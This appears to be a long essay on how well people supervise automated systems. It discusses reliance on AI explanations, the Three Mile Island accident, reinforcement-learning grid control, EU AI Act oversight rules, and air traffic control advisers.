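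These mistakes can happen without a mismatch of concepts. The requirements were written in terms the participants could understand, and each task was a single function they could read and test. The agent's work looked finished, so many participants stopped checking too soon. Two thirds of the agent's solutions in this experiment were wrong, and people supervising a more reliable agent would have even less reason to look closely.

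*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real X-ray experiments that a person and several AI agents ran together. The person caught 12 percent of the errors made by the agents called "cogs" in each of the first two experiments and 26 percent in the third. The person didn't necessarily overlook all the rest, since another agent may have caught an error first. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The record covers only corrected errors, so it leaves out any that nobody caught.

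*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished work and need to supervise agents while they are running. That would give them a chance to stop a harmful action before it happened. But unless the agents called on them often enough to keep them involved, it would also give them the job that Bainbridge thought people could not do for more than half an hour.

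### Do explanations help?

An explanation can make people more likely to accept a machine's answer, whether or not the answer is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from an AI whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance, half of them wrong. Some of the AI's answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the correct answer.

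| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the low scores in the last column would not apply to easier questions. The differences between the rows are more informative.

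Explanations raised accuracy by 11 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. By these figures, they would improve average accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 30 percent of the time. But an operator may care less about average accuracy than about how much harm each kind of error does. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, explanations do more harm than good only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 240 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which could be true in a power station or an aircraft.

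The explanations in this experiment were arguments for the AI's answer and didn't necessarily describe how the AI had reached it. Similarly, the heating panel's message about "low demand" sounds reasonable whether or not it gives the true reason. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an accurate account of a machine's reasoning would help. Its participants were also answering questions at their own pace rather than supervising a plant.

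People rejected the AI's wrong answers more often when the explanation contradicted itself. They were right 30.3 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent when the explanation was consistent. In one case, the AI answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planned them, so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference.

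Sources gave people something else to check. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but opened none. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Michie and Johnston's refutable decisions would likewise help only if people used the evidence they were given.

### Is "mismatch" just a label applied afterwards?

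Once investigators know that an aircraft crashed, they can easily find something the pilot should have done differently. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe a study in which anaesthetists rated the same medical care as substandard when the patient did badly and as acceptable when the outcome was neutral. In other experiments, people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated how predictable it had been, even after researchers warned them about this bias.

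Woods and Cook think "human error" should be the start of an investigation, not its conclusion. Military investigators had blamed pilots for a series of crashes, but in 1947 two psychologists, Fitts and Jones, found that the design of the instruments and controls made certain mistakes likely. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) go further and describe blaming someone for an error as "fundamentally a social and psychological process".

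The same objection applies to blaming a mismatch. Every mental model leaves something out, so after any accident an investigator can find a difference between what the operator believed and how the machine worked. Calling the operator's mental model faulty can therefore be as much a product of hindsight as calling the operator careless, though it may sound kinder.

The label is more convincing if there is evidence of the same confusion outside the accident. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that one Asiana instructor knew of at least three other occasions when the 777's autothrottle had confused pilots. Experienced pilots called the problem the "FLCH trap", after the abbreviation for the autopilot mode. Regulators in the United States and Europe had also warned Boeing about it, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster.

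However, AIN also quotes an NTSB investigator, Roger Cox, who pointed out that Boeing had used the same logic on all its wide-body aircraft since the early 1980s. Decades of safe landings show that the confusion seldom causes a crash by itself. Pilots could have landed safely without understanding the logic, though, because the trap matters only after a particular series of actions.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by writing down the operator's model before anything goes wrong. Rushby suggests taking it from training manuals and using a computer to search for system behavior that would surprise the operator. Researchers can also plant faults in advance, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, so that nobody has to decide afterwards what counted as an error. But their participants missed faults they had the concepts to find. The best-controlled evidence here is therefore about inattention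 and misplaced confidence, while the case for mismatch as a cause of accidents still depends largely on reconstructing what operators were thinking.

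## Nuclear plants and electricity grids

The most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Kopec and Michie reviewed the accident in their 1983 report. It is an obvious place to look for representation mismatch because the plant did a great deal automatically, its operators misunderstood it for hours, and their mistakes made the accident much worse.

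### What happened at Three Mile Island

A reactor of this kind heats water under such high pressure that it stays liquid. Pumps circulate the water between the core and the steam generators, where it heats a separate supply of water. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds both water and steam, keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens.

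The sequence below comes from the President's Commission, the inquiry that President Carter appointed, and from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

| Time from the start | What the plant did | What the panel showed | What the operators concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 seconds | The pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut down. The valve then stuck open. | The light for the relief valve went out. | The valve had closed. |
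| 2 to 5 minutes | Water and steam escaped through the valve. Pressure fell, and emergency pumps started automatically. | Pressure was low, but the water level in the pressuriser was high and rising. | The system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. |
| 74 to 101 minutes | Steam in the water made the main coolant pumps vibrate. | The pumps were vibrating. | The pumps might be damaged, so they turned them off. |
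| After about 100 minutes | The water no longer covered the core, which overheated. | The level in the pressuriser was still high. No instrument measured the level around the core. | Water still covered the core. |
| 142 minutes | The leak stopped when the operators closed a backup valve. | Pressure began to rise. | The relief valve had probably been leaking. |

The light for the relief valve was on whenever the control system was sending power to open the valve, so it showed the command and not the valve's position. The operators had other clues, including a high temperature in the pipe below the valve, but the valve had been leaking slightly for some time and they were used to high readings there. Pressure was also building up in the tank where the leak drained, but the gauge for it was on the back of the control panel.

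The water level misled the operators for a different reason. The gauge on the pressuriser worked, and the tank was nearly full. The NRC explains that in normal operation water always filled the vessel around the core, so designers had seen no need for a gauge there. The operators therefore judged the level in the core from the level in the pressuriser. That usually works, but this leak was at the top of the pressuriser. As pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressuriser, so the only level gauge rose while the system was losing water.

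An operator could have compared the temperature and pressure readings on the panel with a table of boiling points and worked out that the system was filling with steam, but no display made the comparison. At this reactor's normal pressure, about 150 times atmospheric, water boils at about 342°C. At 70 times atmospheric pressure it boils at about 286°C, so water at 290°C is liquid at the normal pressure but boils at the lower one.

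Meanwhile, alarms were sounding. The President's Commission counted more than 100 in the first few minutes, and Michie and Johnston put the number between 100 and 200. The operators could not silence the unimportant ones. The shift supervisor, Bill Zewe, remembered that almost every alarm on one panel was lit, and another operator, Craig Faust, told investigators that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

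### What the 1984 book got wrong

Michie and Johnston open a chapter of *The Creative Computer* with the accident. Later findings contradict their account in several places, and one of the differences affects what the accident shows about operators.

Michie and Johnston write as if the core only threatened to melt during the crisis, but much of it had already melted. Workers got their first look inside about three years later and found far more damage than they expected. Winston (2021), writing for the Idaho National Laboratory, puts the melted material at about 62 metric tons and reports that only 42 of the 177 fuel assemblies were still standing with most of their rods intact. Rempe, Farmer and colleagues (2012) write that at least 45 percent of the core melted and that nearly 19 metric tons of material moved to the bottom of the vessel. Michie and Johnston could not have known all of this,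 since workers removed the top of the vessel only in July 1984.

They also thought a meltdown would cover the countryside with radioactivity. The vessel and the building around it held nearly all the radioactive material, and the NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

The hydrogen bubble that the book describes as "threatening to explode at any minute" was real, but it could not have exploded, because hydrogen needs oxygen to burn and there was practically none inside the vessel. Officials had feared that radiation would produce oxygen by splitting the water, but the surplus hydrogen made any oxygen combine into water again. The President's Commission called the fear groundless. Hydrogen did burn in the surrounding building on the first afternoon. Michie and Johnston quote testimony about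 this burn from James Higgins, an NRC inspector, who recalled that an indication of it was one of many things going on in the control room and that he had not picked it up.

Michie and Johnston's most important error is their claim that the core started to overheat within seconds. In the sequence above, the core stayed covered for more than an hour and a half, so the operators would have had time to act on a good explanation if anyone had given them one.

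### Was it a mismatch?

A part had broken, and the panel did not show it. Every operator would have understood the words "the relief valve is open". Being told this would almost certainly have changed what they did, because someone closed the backup valve soon after suspecting a leak. The undisplayed fault and the lack of a gauge for the core were both cases of hidden state, not mismatches in the strict sense.

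Michie and Johnston put most of the blame on information overload, writing that the operators made more mistakes because they were deluged with alarms, readings and printouts. A committee on the human factors of the accident, chaired by Thomas Malone, also concluded that the flood of information had made it impossible to find the fault and choose the right response. Overload probably explains why the operators missed some of the clues, but it doesn't explain their most damaging decision, which was to cut back the emergency water. They based that decision on a single gauge, which they had noticed and read correctly. With the same gauge, they might have made the same decision in a quiet control room.

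That decision comes closest to a mismatch. The emergency pumps started because the pressure was low, and the operators overrode them because the level was high. The automatic system and the operators were using different signs of the same danger, and the automatic response was correct. The operators had learned in training not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without a cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure. Their training had not prepared them for a leak that made the level rise.

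The operators had concepts of pressure and of a leak, but they didn't understand how the two were connected. They could have learned this from one sentence: if water escapes from the top of the pressuriser, its water level can rise while the core runs dry. Their mental model of the plant was faulty, much like the Asiana pilot's model of the autothrottle. The rule that made the automatic system start the pumps was very simple.

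The same faulty model had misled operators before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators also saw the level rise and cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes, so they avoided serious damage. Engineers at the manufacturer recognised the danger and urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

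A National Academies report on human factors research describes the accident as a "fundamental surprise", Lanir's term for suddenly discovering a mismatch between one's beliefs and reality that existing knowledge can't fully explain or correct. That description is doubtful for the stuck valve itself, because a few engineers already knew about the problem from Davis-Besse. It does fit the industry's wider belief that good equipment would keep a plant safe regardless of what its operators understood.

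The President's Commission called inappropriate operator action the main reason that the incident became a serious accident, but it also criticised the operators' training and procedures, the control room, the company and the NRC. The National Academies give similar reasons for the errors. None of these problems requires a machine that reasons in ways people can't follow.

### Displays built around what a plant is for

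After the accident, companies improved training, bought simulators that matched their own plants, and rewrote emergency procedures. The NRC required a detailed review of every control room and told plants to install a safety parameter display, which gathers the few readings that matter most in an emergency. The NRC let companies negotiate schedules for other improvements to emergency equipment, but did not want the display to wait for those improvements.

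A screen that shows only a few important readings helps operators who are overloaded. It may do less for an operator whose mental model is wrong, because the pressuriser level would have been a natural choice for such a screen. The National Academies asked whether a display's symbols support the way operators think or merely follow the way nuclear engineers describe the physics. They also worried that the industry was answering a human problem with purely technical solutions.

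Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø laboratory, had a more systematic answer. Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy describes the same plant at five levels. Here is how it might apply to a reactor:

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Generate electricity and keep radioactive material contained |
| Abstract function | The physical laws that the plant must obey | The balance of water and heat entering and leaving the core |
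| Generalised function | Processes that serve the purpose | Cooling, circulation, pressure control |
| Physical function | What each piece of equipment does | The relief valve releases steam |
| Physical form | Where the equipment is and what it looks like | The valve is at the top of the pressuriser |

A higher level gives the reason for something, and a lower level shows how the plant achieves it. The emergency pumps, for example, run to restore circulation and cooling, and cooling keeps the core's heat in balance. The panel at Three Mile Island mostly showed the lower levels.

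The balances are especially useful because they hold during faults that nobody has foreseen. If 60 litres of water a minute flow into a tank and 50 flow out, the volume should rise by 10 litres a minute. If it is instead falling by 5 litres a minute, either 15 litres a minute are leaving by some other route or one of the instruments is wrong. An operator can draw that conclusion without having heard of the fault responsible.

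Ecological interface design applies this idea to screens. Rasmussen and Kim Vicente, a Canadian engineer, set out the theory in 1992. They wanted displays that showed the plant's constraints, so that an operator could see a broken balance as a change of shape instead of calculating it from several numbers. In one such display, a bar at the top represents the flow into a tank, a bar at the bottom represents the flow out, and a line joins their ends. The line slopes when the volume should be changing, and something is wrong if the volume moves in the opposite direction from the one the slope indicates.

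Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente tested the approach in the 1990s with a simulated plant that heated water in two tanks and supplied it at set temperatures and rates. Six people ran the plant almost every weekday for six months. Three had an ordinary diagram of its pipes, pumps and valves, and three had an ecological display, which also showed the balances and purposes. On normal runs the two groups ended up about equally fast on average, but those with the ordinary diagram occasionally took more than twice as long as usual. Those with the ecological display were much more consistent and also dealt better with faults.

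With only three people in each group, one unusually good operator could have accounted for much of the difference between the groups. The benefits also depended on how people used the display. Someone who responded only to the shapes on the screen, without thinking about what they stood for, could run the plant smoothly and still understand it poorly. The simulation also supplied every reading the display needed. At Three Mile Island nobody measured the flow through the stuck valve or the level in the core, so a picture of the water balance would have had gaps where the trouble was unless designers had added sensors as well as redrawn the screen.

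Ecological displays also depend on physics that people understand. Mass and energy balances apply to both heating plants and reactors, so a good display could show that closing a valve had kept a heating plant's heat in balance. But it would not show why the system made a decision that depended on the unnamed region of forty readings.

### How a computer learns to switch a power grid

Such a region is more likely to appear in the newer systems that advise grid operators. These operators have to keep the flow on every line below a limit to stop it overheating. They can ask power stations to change their output, which costs money, or change how the lines connect, which costs almost nothing.

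A small example shows why switching can be hard to judge. Suppose a power station at A sends 150 megawatts to a town at C. One line runs directly from A to C, and two more connect them through B. If all three lines are electrically alike, the route through B has twice the reactance (opposition to the flow), so it carries half as much power as the direct line, 50 megawatts compared with 100.

If the direct line can carry only 90 megawatts, it is overloaded. If each of the other lines can carry 160, the operator can remove the overload by disconnecting the direct line, which sends all 150 megawatts through B. The reason for this move fits in a sentence, unlike the reason for separating the king and rook in Thompson's table, though both moves sound like mistakes. The operator can also reasonably object that, with only one route left, a single fault would black out the town.

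Real grids offer far more choices. At a large substation, engineers can attach each line, generator or consumer to either of two metal conductors called busbars. With ten connections there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, arrangements. Swapping the two busbars makes no difference, so only 512 arrangements are distinct. A grid has many substations, and changing one affects power flows at the others.

A learning system can explore these choices by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step, the system receives the state of the grid and chooses an action, and the simulator calculates the new power flows. The system gets a reward for keeping the grid running and loses future rewards if the grid collapses. Over many simulated weeks, training adjusts a neural network to favour actions with a high expected total reward, in which later rewards usually count for slightly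 less.

Suppose the system earns 1 point for every five minutes that the grid survives, and each successive point is worth 1 percent less than the one before. Surviving for *n* steps is then worth

(1 − 0.99^*n*) / 0.01

points. Ten hours is 120 steps, which comes to about 70 points, and surviving indefinitely is worth 100. An operator might therefore read a score of 70 as "this should keep the grid running for about ten hours." But an action with a 70 percent chance of lasting indefinitely and a 30 percent chance of causing an immediate blackout also scores 70. No grid operator would regard those two actions as equally good. The score uses a familiar idea, survival, and still combines its parts in a way that people would not.

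### What the operator can and cannot check

An operator can check the immediate effect of a recommended action by simulating the flows that would follow, and can reject the action if the simulation shows a new overload. This part of the advice is therefore refutable in Michie and Johnston's sense.

Checking that an action is better than the alternatives over the next few hours is much harder. In one of the competitions described below, the system could choose from more than 60,000 switching actions on a grid of only 36 substations. At Michie and Johnston's rate of 18 mental discriminations a second, a person would need about 56 minutes to glance at each action once, and more than six years to consider every sequence of two actions. Experienced operators avoid this search by relying on a small set of manoeuvres they know to work in particular places, and they have the least knowledge to judge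 by when the system recommends something outside that set.

Operators can't tell from an unexplained score whether the system uses different concepts from theirs. The system may score an action highly because it relieves a line that will be busy at six o'clock, a reason any operator could use. Or the score may depend on a combination of hundreds of flows with no simpler description. Researchers could investigate by asking operators to predict which action the system will choose, then testing whether a short explanation improves their predictions on new cases.

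### The grid competitions and AI4REALNET

In 2019, RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). Teams trained agents to operate simulated grids, and the organisers tested the agents on scenarios they had not seen.

The 2020 competition had two tracks. In one, an opponent disconnected lines without warning. The other used a larger grid, with 118 substations and a varying share of renewable power. Doing nothing scored 0, and getting through every scenario scored 80, with up to 20 more points for running the grid efficiently. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, with scores of about 59 and 26. Its agent did clearly better than leaving the grid alone but did not get through every scenario. These scores are six years old, so they are a poor guide to what a system could do today.

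The successful agents were also easier to understand than a neural network alone. They commonly did nothing until a line came close to its limit, chose from a shortened list of actions, and tested the most promising ones in the simulator before acting. An operator can understand these steps, but the learned ranking that determines which actions to test is unexplained.

Because the agents played alone, their scores don't show whether an operator could have caught their mistakes. A later competition came closer to shared control by asking agents to warn a human operator before they got into difficulty and to name the part of the grid where they expected trouble. Warnings were limited, so agents could not raise them constantly. This limit is a sensible response to what happened at Three Mile Island, but the competition simulated the operator's attention and did not test whether a real person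 would understand a warning or know what to do next.

AI4REALNET, a European research project that began in 2023, studies how people and AI work together on electricity grids, railways and air traffic. It considers arrangements in which the AI recommends and a person decides, the two learn from each other, or the AI acts by itself under human supervision. For grids, the project builds on the simulator from the L2RPN competitions. Trials with planted errors would show how often grid operators reject bad advice and how often they reject good advice, which can't be learned from an agent's score alone.

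### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. The evidence does not suggest that automation confused the operators.

The European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E, convened an expert panel. The panel's final report attributes the blackout to several interacting problems, including oscillations in the grid, weak control of voltage, and generators that disconnected in quick succession. About half an hour before the collapse, operators had calmed the oscillations with measures that also tended to raise the voltage. Many solar and wind plants were not set up to help lower it. When the voltage rose too far, plants disconnected to avoid damage, which raised the voltage further. The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and the Spanish grid had collapsed by 12:33:24.

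Representation mismatch played no part in this explanation. No learning system was giving advice that the operators failed to understand, and high voltage is one of the most familiar ideas in their work. The protective devices that disconnected the plants followed simple limits. In the last 27 seconds, people could not have acted in time even with a perfect explanation. The remedies are better voltage control and better settings for protective equipment.

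### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act turns some of Michie and Johnston's demands into law. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
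- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law therefore covers much of what an operator needs to override a decision, but it makes less provision for time. A grid operator may have the right to override a switching action but only a few minutes to decide whether to do so.

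Article 14 also does not require a system to reason in human concepts. A provider might comply by supplying a clear screen, good documentation and a stop button, even if the network's ranking of actions remained unexplained. People could disagree about how much explanation is enough to "correctly interpret" a score of 70. The operators at Three Mile Island had the authority to override the emergency pumps, and they made the accident worse by doing so.

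The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems in the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating, but only those meant to serve as "safety components". A system that automatically disconnects equipment to prevent damage would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a program that only suggests switching actions would, especially if its main purpose is to save money. That may depend on whether a failure of the program would endanger people or property.

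Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 applies to the systems on this list from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The 2026 date stands unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments have approved the postponement.

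## Air traffic control

En-route controllers manage aircraft cruising between airports. They watch a radar display for pairs of aircraft that will come too close, and tell the pilots to change course, height or speed. Controllers call such an instruction a clearance. In the early 1980s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, wanted computers to take over much of this work.

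### Full automation or shared control

Under the FAA's plan, Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), computers would plan a conflict-free path for each aircraft and work out the clearances that kept it there. The early phases would help controllers, and the last, AERA 3, would separate aircraft itself. The FAA described the plan in *The AERA Concept*, dated 24 March 1981, over four months before the controllers' strike, after which President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. *Back To The Future*, Domogala's article for the international controllers' federation, nevertheless presents the project as a response to the strike, which may have made automation more attractive.

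The FAA also commissioned a study from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. *Scenarios for evolution of air traffic control* (Wesson, 1981) compared AERA with an alternative called shared control, in which people would stay responsible for the traffic and computers would help them plan and monitor it. RAND also explored more radical designs. *Distributed Intelligence for Air Fleet Control* (Steeb, Cammarata and colleagues, 1981) described one with a separate processor for each aircraft, which would infer the plans of other aircraft, make its own plan and exchange messages with the other processors.

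Shared control would have avoided one of Bainbridge's ironies, because controllers who separated traffic every day would have kept the skills they needed when the computer failed. But it would have limited traffic to the amount that people could follow with help.

Michie and Johnston pointed out that under either arrangement something would eventually go wrong and a person would have to intervene. They worried most about American plans to put enormous scheduling computations inside "black boxes". They imagined supervisors watching East Coast flights "mysteriously re-routed to Dallas" and wondering whether the system had malfunctioned. They wrote that people can tell fairly easily when a policeman directing traffic is drunk, but that a computer shows no comparable signs when something is wrong with it.

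A strange rerouting could have a simple reason, such as thunderstorms closing the airports in the north-east. The supervisors would then only lack information, and one sentence would reassure them. The case is harder if a computer coordinates thousands of flights and sends one to Dallas because this slightly reduces the total delay across the country. "It reduces total delay" is short and true, but the supervisors could not check it without repeating the computation.

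In 1994 Congress cancelled the computer system that AERA needed, so nobody found out how supervisors would have coped. Nelson, an engineer who worked on the project at the MITRE Corporation, recalls in the memoir *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (2024) that the cost-benefit analysis was favourable. But Domogala quotes Nelson as saying that modernisation would not save "real budget money". Both can be true, since airlines and passengers could have gained while the government paid.

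The expected savings on staff had shrunk. The plan would have merged about 180 local control facilities into 23 or so large centres, but some of the old ones had to stay open as backups, staffed by controllers. Controllers' pay also rose with the traffic their facility handled, so those in the merged centres would have been paid more. Nelson writes that the people involved never agreed on what went wrong, though many colleagues thought the programme had tried to change too much at once. These are problems of cost and management, so we can learn little from the cancellation about whether controllers could have understood AERA.

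American controllers ended up with something closer to shared control. The User Request Evaluation Tool, which grew out of MITRE's work on AERA, warns them of future conflicts and lets them try out a route change before they issue it. *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories* (2013) describes a simulation with 12 controllers in which the computer also proposed a solution to a potential conflict as soon as they began to enter a clearance.

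### Two safe ways to separate the same pair

En-route controllers normally have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same height at 480 knots (8 nautical miles a minute), aircraft A east and aircraft B north. Each is 40 nautical miles from the point where their routes cross, so they will collide in five minutes unless a controller gives at least one of them a new clearance.

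A controller may well see a familiar pattern here and send one aircraft behind the other. Turning B left by 15 degrees makes it cross A's route after A has passed. The turn leaves plenty of room, so the controller doesn't need to calculate the exact distance between them.

An optimiser starts from a goal, such as keeping the aircraft at least 6 miles apart while adding as little distance as possible to their journeys. It then searches through combinations of turns for the best one, which in this case is to turn both aircraft left by about 6 degrees.

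Because the aircraft fly at the same speed, the closest they will come is

*d* = 56.6 × sin((*a* + *b*) / 2)

where *a* and *b* are the left turns of A and B, and 56.6 miles is the distance between them at the start. Only the sum of the two turns matters for safety, so the optimiser is free to divide it up in whatever way costs least. Suppose that an aircraft holds its new course until it is level with the crossing point, then turns back at the same angle to rejoin its route. Its 80 miles of route become 80 / cos(turn) miles.

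| Plan | Turn for A | Turn for B | Closest distance | Total extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's | None | 15° left | 7.4 miles | 2.8 miles |
| Same pattern with a smaller turn | None | 12.2° left | 6.0 miles | 1.8 miles |
| Optimiser's | 6.1° left | 6.1° left | 6.0 miles | 0.9 miles |

Doubling the angle of a small turn roughly quadruples the extra distance, so two small turns add about half as much distance as one turn twice as large. The optimiser's plan takes about 14 seconds less flying than the controller's, but the controller has to give two instructions instead of one and remember to bring both aircraft back to their routes.

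This is a mild mismatch at most. The true reason is that two small turns add less flying time than one big one, which any controller could understand. A controller who still preferred to send B behind A would be disagreeing about whether saving 14 seconds is worth the trouble. The reason would be much harder to state if the optimiser had also accounted for the paths of twenty other aircraft.

An optimiser can also leave out important factors. *Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution* describes interviews with controllers in Southern California about what they need to know in dangerous weather, and about situations where a mathematically optimal solution is inadequate.

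Not all controllers see the same pattern. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave 14 Swedish controllers and trainees a right-angle conflict much like this one. Four of the 14 usually solved it by instructing both aircraft, so the optimiser's plan might have looked natural to them.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

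Strategic conformance is how closely a machine's solution resembles the one its operator would have chosen. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, reports that controllers' reluctance to accept automated advice had held back several earlier tools for resolving conflicts between aircraft. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had tried to build one around controllers' own rules of thumb, but such a tool could not guarantee that its solutions would match those of any particular controller.

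The European project MUFASA avoided this problem by presenting human solutions as a machine's advice. Sixteen professional controllers at Shannon in Ireland first solved a series of conflicts by themselves in a simulator. About two weeks later, they worked through the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable solution. The researchers had rotated the map and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

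The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice. In some runs the computer acted only if they accepted, and in others it acted unless they rejected the advice. This difference had no detectable effect, so the researchers combined the results.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of advice | 256 | 256 |
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
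| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The controllers clearly accepted familiar advice more readily, but they still rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions, or 25%. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, gives the number rejected as 61.) They rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions, which suggests that the difference in style accounts for only about 18 of those percentage points and that much of the resistance had other causes.

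The amount of traffic affected acceptance almost as much as familiarity did. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of the advice when the simulated airspace was busy and 57.0 percent when it was quiet. Westin suggests that when traffic was heavy, controllers were under time pressure and did not fully evaluate the advice. Heavy traffic cannot have helped them understand the advice, so a high acceptance rate is poor evidence that they understood it.

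In their follow-up, Westin and colleagues looked for reasons controllers would reject their own solutions. One possibility was that controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time. The Swedish participants faced the right-angle conflict four times, and ten of the 14 were consistent throughout by at least one of the researchers' ways of classifying solutions. Across the several experiments combined in the thesis, controllers were consistent about broad choices, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind the other. They were much less consistent about whether to turn an aircraft left or right, and by how much. A replayed solution could therefore match a controller's general approach but still seem wrong in its details.

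The researchers also tested whether controllers distrusted machines by telling five experienced controllers that some advice came from another controller and some from automation. In questionnaires the controllers preferred the human adviser, but the stated source made little difference to what advice they accepted. With only five people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

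The display seems to have affected which solutions controllers considered good. When nine trainees used a fuller diagram showing safe and unsafe combinations of course and speed, they began to solve more conflicts by changing speed. The replays showed solutions they had found with the simpler diagram, which they might no longer have chosen.

Controllers who rejected their own earlier solutions may have found better ones, so these rejections were not necessarily mistakes. The experiment also could not show whether controllers would catch bad advice, because all the advice worked and the controllers knew it would.

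### An adviser that learned from controllers

The MAHALO project replaced the disguised replays with machine learning and tested whether explanations would also help. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and offered advice on conflicts.

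The advice came from three kinds of model. A group model learned from many controllers' solutions, using pictures of the diagram that showed safe and unsafe courses. The researchers wanted to train a personal model for each controller in the same way but had too little data, so they built each one from patterns in that controller's solutions. The third model ignored the controllers' preferences. It treated each aircraft as repelled by other aircraft and attracted to its destination. It learned by trial and error how far ahead to look and how much separation to aim for, in order to keep aircraft safely apart with as little deviation from their paths as possible.

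The researchers also varied how much explanation the controllers saw. The screen showed the recommended course alone, the course with the diagram, or both with a short text that included the target separation. The table shows how the controllers rated their agreement with the three kinds of advice in two conflicts.

| Place and conflict | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° crossing | Optimised | Personal and group |
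| Italy, 134° crossing | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68° crossing | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, 134° crossing | Personal and group | Optimised |

Personal advice did not always do best, perhaps because the personal models were weak. Each model was based on only six examples of a conflict, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned or in which direction.

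The optimised advice was also quite different in the two countries, because the researchers had given the learning program different options. In Italy it appeared about 20 seconds into the run and aimed for a separation of roughly 7 miles. In Sweden it appeared more than a minute later and aimed for more than 10 miles. The advice was optimal only given the options and goals the designers had chosen, so a controller could reasonably disagree with either version.

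More explanation had no overall effect on how controllers responded and, if anything, seemed to make them less favourable. Westin and colleagues found a likely reason when they grouped the controllers by how much separation each preferred. In the 134° crossing in Italy, with the fullest explanation, controllers whose preference was close to the optimised target typically left the separation unchanged, while the others typically changed it by about 2.6 miles.

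That looks like a good result for explanation, even though acceptance didn't rise. The text told controllers something true about the advice in terms they already used, and those who disagreed could correct it. Michie and Johnston intended refutable decisions to work this way. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Union's summary of the project, also notes that transparency ought to make people less willing to accept poor advice.

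In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) drew up guidelines from the MAHALO project. They thought the greatest benefits came from advice that matched the controller's preferences and explained little, and wrote that transparency is not required "as long as the system is doing the right thing". But controllers have to supervise the system because it might not be doing the right thing. A faulty system that had learned a controller's habits could make a dangerous suggestion that looked familiar. MAHALO did not test this with deliberately faulty advice.

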